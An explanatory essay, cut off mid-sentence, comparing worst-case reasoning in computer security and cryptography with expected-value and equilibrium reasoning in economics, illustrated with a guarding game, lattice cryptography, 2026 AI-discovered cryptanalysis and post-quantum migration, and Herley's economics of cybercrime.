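# Worst-case reasoning in computer security and expected-outcome reasoning in economics, applied to AI risk

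## Two ways of judging a danger

Worst-case reasoning and expected-value reasoning are two ways of judging a plan whose outcome is uncertain. Worst-case reasoning judges the plan by the worst outcome possible under stated assumptions, however improbable. Expected-value reasoning judges it by the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. People who work in computer security or in cryptography, the mathematics of secret and tamper-proof messages, learn to think about the worst case because an attacker who wants a bad outcome often determines what happens. Economists learn to average over outcomes and to ask what happens once everyone has responded to their incentives.

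Security researchers and economists both now argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence, and their training does not determine their conclusions. An economist who multiplies a small probability of human extinction by an enormous loss can be more worried than a security researcher who sees no plausible attacker.

### The security mindset

The best-known account of the security habit is *The Security Mindset* (2008), by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. He describes opening an ant farm with a friend and finding no ants, only a card to fill in with an address so that the company could mail some. The friend was surprised that ants came by mail, but Schneier was struck that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. His other example is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables so they can later prove ownership. Schneier noted that someone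 could instead paint it on another person's valuables and then call the police.

Both products work well as long as the customer is the person the designer had in mind. He wrote that engineers think about how to make things work. The security mindset is the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail. In the comments on the essay, several readers objected that any decent engineer thinks about failure too. Another reader answered that engineers mostly study failures that nobody intends, such as those caused by floods, weak soil and lightning, while security people study failures that somebody arranges. Such a person can seek out a target that is unprotected.

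Security researchers use the term "adaptive opponent" for someone or something that chooses how to attack after seeing the defence. Because the search for possible failures could go on forever, they limit it with a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they can do and what they want. "Worst case" then means the worst that this attacker could do, which is much narrower than the worst anyone can imagine. MIRI's *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* applied this way of thinking to AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of that institute, later based an argument about AI alignment on it.

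### Averages and equilibria

A house worth $300,000 with a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down this year carries an expected loss of $300. Nobody ever loses $300. Almost every owner loses nothing, and a few lose everything. The typical case, meaning the outcome that usually occurs, is therefore a poor guide to the expected value whenever rare losses are huge. Statisticians speak of a fat tail when extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average, and there even a long and quiet record can say little about the true expected loss. (Economists usually average utility, a measure of how much each outcome matters to the person choosing, instead of dollars. The arithmetic is the same.)

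Economists also use equilibrium reasoning, which means predicting the state in which no party gains by changing what it does, given what the others do. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight described the underlying idea with goods that move from places where they are cheap to places where they are expensive. Each shipment shrinks the price difference that made it worth sending, and the movement stops when the difference is gone. An equilibrium can be unpleasant. Because it is a forecast of where behaviour settles after people have adjusted to one another, it can also differ from what usually happens now and from any average of past records.

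### A guard and an attacker

These rules can lead to very different choices in a small game. A defender decides each day whether to post a guard, which costs 10 and stops any attack, and an attacker decides whether to attack. If an attack succeeds, the defender loses 500 and the attacker gains 100. If a guard stops it, the attacker loses 20.

| | Attacker attacks | Attacker stays away |
|---|---|---|
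| **Defender guards** | Defender −10, attacker −20 | Defender −10, attacker 0 |
| **Defender does not guard** | Defender −500, attacker +100 | Defender 0, attacker 0 |

Suppose the defender expects an attack on 1% of days, whether or not a guard is posted. Leaving the door open then leads to an average loss of 5 a day (1% of 500), while a guard costs 10, so a defender who goes by expected value doesn't post a guard. A defender who goes by the worst case compares a loss of 500 with a loss of 10 and posts the guard every day. Someone who considers only the typical day, when there is no attack, sees no need for a guard, and would see none even if the possible loss were 500,000.

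The problem with the expected-value answer is its assumption that the chance of an attack stays at 1% "whatever the defender does." Once the attacker learns that the guard has gone, each attack earns 100 and risks nothing, so attacks come every day and the defender loses 500 a day instead of the forecast 5. The 1% figure was accurate, but only for attackers who usually faced a guard. Economists have long warned policymakers against this mistake, because a pattern that held under one policy may not hold under another.

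No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the defender always guards, the attacker stays away and the guard is a waste of money. If the defender never guards, the attacker always attacks and the defender wants the guard back. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random. Let *p* be the share of days with a guard. An attack earns the attacker 100(1 − *p*) − 20*p* on average, which is zero when *p* is 5/6. Let *q* be the share of days with an attack. An open door costs the defender 500*q* on average, which equals the price of the guard when *q* is 2%. So the defender guards on five days in six and the attacker attacks on 2% of days, both at random.

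In that equilibrium, the defender pays about 8.33 a day for guards and loses about 1.67 a day to attacks that get through, for a total of 10. Guarding every day, as the worst-case rule requires, also costs 10. The rule therefore costs nothing extra on average against an opponent who responds, although it looks extravagant against a fixed 1% forecast.

If the defender's loss from an attack rises tenfold, to 5,000, the defender still guards five days in six, because that share depends only on the attacker's gains and losses. The attack rate, however, falls to 0.2%, because the defender would guard every day if attacks were any more frequent. An analyst who had only the attack record might wrongly conclude that the danger had shrunk.

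How often the defender should guard also depends on what the attacker can see. An attacker who can check each morning whether the guard is there will strike on every unguarded day, so the defender should guard every day. If the attacker knows only the long-run share of guarded days, and the defender can credibly commit to that share in advance, then guarding slightly more than five days in six gives every attack a negative expected payoff. Attacks then stop at a cost of a little over 8.33 a day, and the worst-case rule of guarding every day costs slightly more than necessary.

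### Maximin and Harsanyi's objection

Decision theorists call the worst-case rule maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. The philosopher John Rawls made it famous outside the field. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he imagined people who must agree on the institutions of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. He argued that they would choose by maximin, and so would judge a society by how its worst-off members fare.

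The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, thought a return to maximin was a step backwards. He recalled that maximin and related rules had been the prevailing answer to decisions under uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, until people noticed that they led to unreasonable choices. In his example, a New Yorker has two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires taking the New York job, however small the chance of a crash and however good the work in Chicago. By the same reasoning, nobody could cross a street or drive over a bridge.

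Harsanyi saw maximin's flaw as a failure of continuity. As the probability of disaster shrinks towards zero, a sensible person's choice should change at some point, but a maximin choice never does. In the guarding game, that point is a 2% chance of attack. Above it, an expected-value defender and a maximin defender both post the guard, which fits Harsanyi's remark that maximin gives reasonable advice only where it roughly agrees with expected utility. Below it, only the maximin defender does. If attacks came once in a million days regardless of the guard, leaving the door open would lose 0.0005 a day on average, and the maximin defender would still give up 10 a day to guard it.

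Maximin can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose there is a tiny chance that an attack gets past the guard. The worst outcome with a guard is now a loss of 510, the attack plus the guard's wages, compared with 500 without one. A strict maximin defender would therefore go without the guard. Adding one possible outcome reverses the choice, which is why security researchers define the threat model so carefully before they reason about the worst case.

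Harsanyi's examples, though, involve dangers that don't depend on who is exposed to them. A plane doesn't crash because a particular passenger has boarded it. He argued that people who follow maximin behave as if the worst outcome had a probability of one, or nearly one, and that nothing could justify such a number. He is right about the plane, but when an attacker is watching an open door, "nearly one" may be a good estimate of the chance that the attacker will use it.

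Half a century earlier, Knight had raised the question of where probabilities come from. He observed that people use the word "risk" both for chances that can be measured, like the share of houses that burn in a year, and for chances that cannot. A business can plan around the measurable ones almost as if they were certain costs. Economists now use the term "Knightian uncertainty" for cases where the probabilities are unknown. Rawls relied on a similar distinction when he objected to using probabilities in his thought experiment because no empirical evidence supported them.

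Harsanyi answered that nobody can avoid using probabilities. If someone is offered a free choice between $100 if a candidate wins the next election and $100 if that candidate loses, picking the first bet means acting as if the candidate's chance of winning is at least one half. Picking the second means acting as if it is at most one half. This is true even if the person never thought of a number. People who decline to name a probability still use one, but without checking it. This is a strong argument about consistency, but it doesn't help anyone find the right probability. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about justice because they were modelling different moral ideals, not because of a technical mistake in decision theory.

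### Schneier against the worst case

In 2008, Schneier praised people who cannot enter a shop without noticing how they might steal from it. In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010), he criticized what looks like the same habit. A conference moderator had asked a panel of security leaders for their nightmare scenarios, and other panelists described the usual large-scale attacks on power grids and banks. Schneier said his nightmare was that people keep talking about their nightmare scenarios.

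His main complaint is one an economist would make. Worst-case thinking is "only half of the cost-benefit equation," because it lists what could go wrong with an action but leaves out the action's benefits and the cost of the precaution. (Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, has made a related criticism of the security advice that experts give to ordinary users.) Worst-case thinking also replaces probability with imagination. Because people cannot work out what is likely to go wrong, they speculate about what could, and then act as if it were certain. Anyone who wants to do something must then prove that the worst case is impossible. The method can also support either side of almost any question. For example, a nuclear power plant might melt down, but without the plant, the country might run short of power and slide into anarchy.

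Schneier's 2008 essay largely explains how one person can hold both views, in a passage about a car dealership. A student on a security course at the University of Washington had collected her car after a service by giving the attendant only her last name. She wrote a blog post on how a thief could exploit this, and asked whether it made sense for the dealership to be so lax. Schneier was curious about that too, and wanted to know about the dealer's liability and insurance, but he treated it as a separate question for people who know the business. People use the security mindset to find a weakness, but whether to fix it depends on what the fix costs, how often thieves would exploit it, and who pays for the stolen car. In 2010 he was attacking people who find a possible disaster and act on it without weighing such factors.

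This reconciles the essays when someone can do the weighing, but it works less well when the probabilities are missing. A reader pointed this out in a comment on the blog copy of Schneier's *Worst-Case Thinking*, arguing that nobody has a probability distribution for nearly unique events and that inventing one is worse than admitting ignorance. The reader's example was the mathematics banks used to price mortgage securities before the financial crisis. Knight made the same point, and the 2010 essay has no real reply to it. Schneier was right to object to substituting a vivid imagination for evidence, but his objection also applies to made-up probabilities.

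### Exceptions in both fields

Worst-case analysis has long caused trouble in computer science too. Computer scientists usually rate an algorithm by its running time on the hardest possible input, and by that measure the simplex method, one of the most useful algorithms ever written, does very badly. It solves linear programs, problems such as finding the cheapest shipping plan that meets every order. The possible plans form a many-sided solid, and the method moves along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best one. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in practice the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. Yet in 1972 mathematicians constructed problems on which a standard version of the method needs exponentially many steps, so that each added variable can double the work.

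The obvious remedy was to average over cases, and in the 1970s and 1980s researchers proved that the simplex method is fast on average over random linear programs. But random linear programs differ greatly from the ones that companies solve, so the result explains little about the method's speed in practice. The defender's 1% had the same problem, because it was an average over the wrong days.

*Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (Spielman and Teng, 2001) combines worst-case and average-case analysis. An adversary chooses the worst input it can, then the analyst changes every number in that input slightly at random and averages the running time over those changes. By this measure the simplex method needs only polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Inputs that make it much slower exist, but small random changes to them are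 enough to make the method fast again. In an interview for SciLogs' *What is smoothed analysis?*, Spielman repeated Teng's remark that nobody could build such an input while wearing boxing gloves.

The original bound was too large to be a practical forecast, growing with the 55th power of the number of variables and the 86th power of the number of constraints. Later researchers replaced the power on the constraints with a logarithmic term, and *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) lowered the power on the variables from 3.25 to 2.75. Bach and colleagues also criticize the model itself. They note that fewer than 0.1% of the entries in most real linear programs are nonzero, while the model adds random noise to every entry. More noise also improves the theoretical guarantee, although software manuals tell users to enter their data as precisely as they can.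 Before choosing the assumptions for their alternative, Bach and colleagues read source code and interviewed developers to learn how the software is written.

Meanwhile, the worst-case outlook for the simplex method has worsened. Kalai (2026) reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in November 2026. On some of these solids, even the shortest route between two corners has more steps than any polynomial allows, so no rule for choosing the next edge can make the simplex method quick on every problem from every starting corner. OpenAI also announced an algorithm for linear programming with a strong worst-case guarantee. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts calls the conjecture and the search for such an algorithm the two big open problems in optimization. The simplex method still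 handles the same shipping plans as easily as it did before the conjecture was disproved.

Economists have moved the other way, toward worst-case reasoning. A central bank sets interest rates using a model of the economy that it knows is wrong somewhere. In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, Hansen and Sargent (2010) borrow robust control from engineering to find a policy that works acceptably across a set of models close to the bank's own. The bank imagines an opponent who picks whichever of those models would do the most harm, which keeps the policy from depending on details that the bank has no reason to trust. To limit the opponent's choices, Hansen and Sargent ask how easily the available data could distinguish a rival model from the bank's own. The bank can disregard rivals that the data would easily rule out.

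Gilboa and Schmeidler gave this kind of caution a foundation in the theory of choice in 1989. Behind their work stands an experiment proposed by Daniel Ellsberg in 1961. One urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the known urn whether the prize is for red or for black. No single probability can justify both preferences, since the unknown urn would have to contain less than half red and less than half black. On Harsanyi's view such people are being inconsistent. Gilboa and Schmeidler took the pattern seriously and worked out which rules of choice produce it. Their decision maker holds a set of probability distributions *C* instead of one, and values an act *f* by its lowest expected utility over that set:

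*J*(*f*) = min over *P* in *C* of E<sub>*P*</sub>[*u*(*f*)]

Here *u* is utility and E<sub>*P*</sub> is the average under the distribution *P*. The rule, known as maxmin expected utility, is to choose the act with the highest *J*. Like smoothed analysis, it computes averages and then takes the worst one.

In the guarding game, with attacks that do not depend on the guard, it covers the full range between the two habits. A defender who is sure that the chance of attack is 1% has only one distribution to consider and leaves the door open as before. If the evidence allows anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, leaving the door open loses at most 7.5 a day on average, and the defender still leaves it open. If the evidence allows anything up to 5%, that maximum rises to 25, and the defender guards the door. A defender who cannot rule out any probability from zero to one is using plain maximin and guards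 every day.

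## Encryption standards built for unknown attackers

Gilboa and Schmeidler's decision maker needs at least a set of probabilities, which the designer of an encryption standard usually does not have. The standard may have to protect a message for thirty years against people the designer will never hear of, who may use machines and mathematics that do not exist yet. Cryptographers therefore make generous assumptions about what an attacker may know and do, rather than predicting who will attack, and ask whether the system would remain secure.

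### An attacker who knows everything but the key

Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows a system's whole design and lacks only the key. This assumption, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, dates from 1883, when the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in *La Cryptographie militaire* that an army's cipher should stay secure even after the system has fallen into enemy hands. Any of the thousands of people and devices that share a design can leak it, and replacing it takes years, while a key belongs to one user, who can replace it in seconds. Publishing the design also lets outsiders look for flaws before anyone depends on it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has chosen several of its encryption standards through open contests in which researchers attack one another's entries.

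An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every key. The one-time pad withstands even this attacker, but it needs a random key as long as all the messages it will ever protect. A strict follower of maximin would use only one-time pads and spend a great deal on couriers to carry the keys. Cryptographers instead assume that the attacker's computing power is enormous but finite, so their worst case depends on the mathematical belief that certain problems take too long to solve.

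### Games and reductions

To state what "secure" means, cryptographers describe a game between an attacker and the system. The system draws a key at random. The attacker picks two messages of equal length, the system flips a coin to choose one of them, encrypts it and hands over the result, and the attacker guesses which message it was. Blind guessing wins half the time, so what counts is the attacker's advantage:

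advantage = Pr[the attacker guesses right] − 1/2

A scheme is secure in this sense if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing has more than a negligible advantage. In a stricter version, the attacker may also submit any other encrypted message and receive its contents. Few real eavesdroppers are in such a strong position, but the game is designed this way because a scheme that withstands this attacker also withstands weaker ones.

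Nobody can test every possible attacker, so the proof uses a reduction, which shows how to turn any successful attack into a method for solving a mathematical problem that people believe to be hard. A scheme that Oded Regev published in 2005 is simple enough to follow with small numbers. It is based on a problem called learning with errors, and all its sums wrap around at a fixed number, here 101, as hours do at 12.

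The receiver's secret is the pair (7, 20). The receiver picks a random pair, say (10, 3), and computes 10 × 7 + 3 × 20 = 130, which wraps around at 101 to 29. The receiver adds a small random error of 1 and publishes (10, 3) with 30. A second random pair, (4, 50), gives 18, and with an error of −2 the receiver publishes it with 16. A sender adds the two published lines to get (14, 53) with 46. To send a 1, the sender adds 50, about half of 101, to the 46 and gets 96. The receiver computes 14 × 7 + 53 × 20, which wraps around to 47, and subtracts it from 96. The result is 49, which is close to 50, so the bit was a 1. If the sender had sent a 0, the result would have been −1, which is close to 0. Without the errors, anyone could find the secret from the two published lines by school algebra. Real schemes use hundreds of numbers and many lines, and the sender adds up a random selection of them.

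If someone secretly replaces the published lines with purely random numbers, and there are enough lines, the encrypted bit looks random whether it is a 0 or a 1, and every attacker wins half the time. An attacker who wins 60% of games with genuine lines and 50% with fake ones can therefore be used to tell the two apart, and Regev showed how to recover the secret from that ability. So breaking the encryption is at least as hard as solving learning with errors.

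The proof does not establish how hard that is. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, makes the same point about public-key cryptography in general. Cryptographers can often prove that an efficient attack would solve a particular problem, but how hard that problem is remains an open question.

### Hard for a random key

"Worst case" has two meanings here, and confusing them has led to broken ciphers. A worst-case attacker is the worst one imaginable within the rules of the game. A mathematical problem is hard in the worst case if every algorithm is slow on at least some inputs. Worst-case hardness is not enough for encryption, because a user's key may be one of the easy inputs. The problem has to be hard for a key drawn at random, which computer scientists call average-case hardness.

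In 1978, Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption scheme that relied on the difficulty of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. In the worst case, this problem is as hard as any problem whose answers are easy to check. Four years later, Adi Shamir broke the basic scheme with a fast algorithm, because its keys were made by disguising lists for which the problem is easy. A cipher would fail in the same way if its keys were as easy to break as the simplex method's everyday inputs are to solve.

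Lattices link the hardness of a problem's worst cases to the hardness of its random cases. A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the crossings on graph paper but in hundreds of dimensions and usually skewed. When the grid is described by long, slanted steps, finding a very short step from one point to another is hard. In 1996, Miklós Ajtai proved that anyone who could efficiently solve random instances of one lattice problem could also efficiently find approximate solutions to related problems in every lattice. Regev's 2005 paper did the same for learning with errors, though part of the conversion requires a quantum computer. If no efficient quantum algorithm can solve these problems in every lattice, then none can break more than a negligible share of random keys.

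The theorems offer less protection than they seem to. They describe how difficulty grows as keys become very large, but they are too loose to determine a particular key size, so designers choose sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attacks would need. Most standards also use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes keys smaller and computation faster. The guarantee for those schemes depends on problems being hard for the hardest lattices in the structured family, and the structure might make them easier for the whole family.

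### The refuted hypothesis

The same distinction explains why a famous refutation in October 2026 left encryption standing. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each of which involves three variables. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow recalls the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999: there is some *c* > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2<sup>*cn*</sup> for *n* variables. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes it as a claim about worst-case time. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time is, apart from smaller factors,

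2<sup>O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)</sup>

The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero, so no fixed *c* works, but the fraction shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of one, the exponent is still about 97% of *n* at a million variables.

Anyone can write the search for a cipher's key as a 3-SAT formula, but the formula has far more variables than the key has bits. If a 128-bit key leads to a formula with 10,000 variables, the new algorithm needs more than 2<sup>10,000</sup> steps on the same generous assumptions, while trying every key takes only 2<sup>128</sup>. Public-key encryption has never required exponential hardness. Mathematicians have long known ways to factor large numbers in less than exponential time, and users of RSA, which relies on factoring, responded with longer keys. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026),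 Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat the solvers engineers already use for 3-SAT formulas.

The refutation did have some consequences for lattices. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a note that lists ChatGPT as its author "with a lot of prompting" from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, applies the refutation to structured schemes and derives attacks that are slightly faster than exponential in theory. They would overtake existing attacks only at astronomical sizes. The refutation did more serious damage to the practice of treating decades of failure to find a faster algorithm as evidence that a problem is hard. Many researchers trusted the Exponential Time Hypothesis on that basis, and cryptographers trust learning with errors for much the same reason.

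### HAWK and the lattice papers

By then an AI model had already changed one contest. HAWK was a lattice-based candidate for a NIST standard on digital signatures, which prove that a message or a software update comes from its stated source. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a way to recover HAWK's secret keys. Against HAWK-256, a deliberately weak version for attackers to practise on, the attack took 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) gave Anthropic's estimates for all three versions:

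| Version | Estimated cost before | Estimated cost after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (work factor) | 2<sup>64</sup> | 2<sup>38</sup> |
| HAWK-512 (gate operations) | 2<sup>150</sup> | 2<sup>108</sup> |
| HAWK-1024 (gate operations) | 2<sup>288</sup> | 2<sup>182</sup> |

A machine performing a billion billion gate operations a second would still need about ten million years to break HAWK-512. In almost any other engineering discipline, that would be a comfortable margin. But one researcher and a model had cut the computation required for the attack by a factor of about four trillion in roughly a week, and nobody could assign probabilities to how much another week's work would cut. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme rather than restore the lost margin with larger parameters. As Anthropic noted, no production software had to change, because nobody had deployed HAWK.

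The HAWK result was also easy to believe. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a blog on applied cryptography, pointed out that anyone can run such an attack and see whether it recovers keys. The blog said Anthropic's second July result, a faster attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher, takes much more care to check because the attack is still impractical.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices. One gives a quantum algorithm for the structured family of lattices behind two NIST standards: ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both standards are post-quantum, meaning they are designed to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and its main alternative, elliptic-curve cryptography, but nobody has built one yet.

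Anthropic had shown the results two weeks earlier to several outside cryptographers, who responded as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time, for lattices of degree *n* and rank *k*, as *n* raised to the power poly(*k*) log(*n*), where poly(*k*) is some polynomial in *k*. For a fixed rank, that grows far more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by raising *k*, which makes the algorithm much slower. CIRG estimated that using it against even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations. That is vastly more than the best earlier attacks need, and those were already infeasible.

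CIRG expected researchers to improve the attack soon, but did not know whether the improvements would ever matter at real key sizes. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who thought that much depends on whether anyone can reduce the computation that a higher rank requires. The other findings were reassuring. Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. Still, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the two standards over the long run.

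CIRG advised everyone to keep moving to post-quantum schemes, because a quantum computer far smaller than the new attack requires would break the older schemes. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, told organisations already using the lattice standards to do nothing for now, because he thought a mistake made while hurriedly replacing keys was more likely to expose their data than the new algorithm.

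### The December warnings

Two days after the lattice papers, the US National Security Agency told operators and suppliers of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the release, in which the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" and that these, together with quantum computing, posed a significant threat. In a separate statement with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office, the NSA said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat."

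Those two sentences are compatible because the joint statement is a forecast for the general public, while the release is advice to people whose secrets and equipment may have to last for decades. Those people have to plan for what an attacker could do by the end of that time.

On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they were the source. In a joint statement quoted in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026), they said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies are moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. They also said that the weaknesses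 are unrelated to the lattice papers, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin adds that the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid, but no immediate threat.

The companies have not said which algorithms are affected or what an attack would cost, so outsiders have had to guess. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda noticed that the NSA asked operators to check for several kinds of 256-bit elliptic curve but not for RSA. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that these curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified larger curves and RSA. The NSA's list would probably look the same with or without a new attack, so it is weak evidence either way.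 BagheeraAltered (2026), in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where*, reports that Google has since set 15 March 2027 as the date after which its Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on one of the suspect curves. That fits Valsorda's reading better, although Google could be acting out of caution.

OpenAI has been cautious about this research too. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a report in The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break cryptography. But in the December statement, the two companies opposed restrictions on American labs, arguing that others are doing research as well. Their argument is close to Kerckhoffs's, since a defender should assume that someone else will find a flaw if it is in the mathematics. The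 companies are still withholding their methods, which gives defenders more time but also leaves them unsure what to replace first.

### What the caution costs

Planning for an unknown attacker is practical in encryption because a larger margin of safety often requires little extra computation. Moving from a 128-bit to a 256-bit AES key increases the number of scrambling rounds from 10 to 14, about 40% more work for the user, but multiplies the work of trying every key by 2<sup>128</sup>.

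Hybrid schemes add another safety margin with little overhead. Two computers agree on one secret by an older method and another by ML-KEM, then mix the two, so an attacker has to break both. The most common hybrid adds roughly 2,300 bytes to the start of a connection, less than a small picture on a web page. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, already uses ML-KEM, usually in a hybrid. The NSA used to discourage hybrids but now accepts them, which Valsorda takes as a sign that the agency is in a hurry.

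Delay is unusually harmful because an eavesdropper can record traffic today and decrypt it years later. The NSA says that adversaries are already recording traffic. Suppose an organisation needs four years to migrate, its messages must stay secret for ten, and a practical attack arrives in year 12. Any recorded message sent between year 2 and year 4 will become readable before its ten years are up, and no later upgrade can protect it. Delay is less harmful for signatures, since a forgery works only while someone still accepts the old kind.

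A broken standard would also be a correlated failure, in which many systems fail together from one cause and their risks don't average out. An insurer can cover house fires because most houses don't burn in the same year. If a widely used cipher fails, every bank and hospital that relies on it is exposed in the same week, and they all need the same few specialists. An economist using averages can therefore reach the same conclusion as the cryptographer. If migration costs $50 billion and a general break would cost $5 trillion, migrating pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a break by at least one percentage point.

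Migration is still a burden. The smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature, and opening a web page usually involves several signatures. Operators have to find every place where old algorithms are in use, including equipment that nobody can update. The US government has moved its own deadline from 2035 to 2030. A security executive whom Otto interviewed expected the most trouble at critical infrastructure and other organisations short of money and staff. CIRG has asked for more standards built on different mathematics, even if they are somewhat less efficient, and meeting that request would add to the work.

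This spending also covers only one part of the defence. In the security game, the attacker can do almost anything with encrypted messages but cannot steal the laptop that holds the key or trick its owner into handing over a password. Britain's cyber agency advised migrating at a measured pace and told most users to keep improving their general security. Even Valsorda, who wants the new algorithms everywhere as soon as possible, conceded that flaws that let an intruder run code on a server might still matter more.

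## Why most internet users are not hacked

Most bank customers who use a pet's name as their password don't have their money stolen. Security people often say that a system is only as strong as its weakest link, and by that rule these customers should be losing their money, even if the bank's encryption can withstand an attacker with enormous computing power. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley asks why everyone isn't hacked every day if the rule holds for everyone.

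The rule is based on a picture of one user, Alice, and one attacker, Mallory, who has a list of possible attacks. If Mallory keeps trying until something works, Alice has to block every attack on the list, and blocking all but one does her no good. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) restates the idea for the age of AI: a defender must account for every path because an attacker needs only one that works.

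The model in which Alice faces Mallory, an attacker who never gives up, does not fit a large population of users. About two billion people were online when Herley wrote. Even with two million criminals, a third of the number of software developers in the world, there would be 1,000 users for each criminal, so very few users could have a persistent attacker of their own.

Dinei Florêncio and Herley had already proposed an explanation in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). An attacker who targets millions of people bears the cost of every attempt, including the failures, so the outcome depends on the combined defences of everyone targeted. They call this a sum-of-effort defence, as opposed to a weakest-link one. Their example is a dog's name used as a password. Knowing the name occasionally opens a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names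 are worth. If each name takes $1 of work to find, one in 1,000 opens an account, and the thief keeps $200 from each account, the thief spends $1 million to collect $200,000. The thousand people with this terrible password are safe because the attack would lose money.

### The attacker's profit condition

Herley writes the constraint as

E[*G*] − *C* > 0

where *G* is the gain from an attack and *C* is its cost. The average covers failed attacks as well as successful ones, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into money. This is expected-value reasoning from the criminal's side. In the guarding game the attacker's gains and losses were simply given, and here they have to come from somewhere.

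If attacks cost nothing, or if the prize were infinite, the condition would not rule out any attack, and Alice would again have to block them all. Herley argues that the cost of cybercrime is not negligible, though people often treat it that way. If attacks were free, Herley says, criminals would attack every target all the time, and people would wonder why there was so little spam.

How an attack's cost grows with the number of victims matters more than how large the cost is. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of victims adds very little to the cost, or *C*(2*N*) ≪ 2*C*(*N*). Mass phishing emails and self-spreading viruses are scalable. They reach nearly everyone, so everyone needs protection from them, but they are also easy to notice, which alerts defenders and attracts rival criminals. Most kinds of attack are non-scalable, meaning their cost rises in proportion to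 the number of targets. Researching where someone went to school to answer a security question takes as long for the millionth person as for the first. Some frauds are scalable only at first. The "Nigerian prince" email goes to millions of people for almost nothing, but the scammer must then spend weeks manipulating each person who replies.

### Finding someone worth attacking

Because a non-scalable attack costs money each time, the attacker has to choose targets well. In an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argued that such an attacker needs wealth to be concentrated in a few people and visible from outside. Wealth is often concentrated, but it is much harder to tell from outside who would fall for an attack and pay.

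Call a target viable if the attack would work and would bring in more than it costs. Let *d* be the share of people who are viable, and *T* the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to break even. The attacker looks for signs, such as an occupation or a postcode, that are more common among viable targets. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, when *d* is small,

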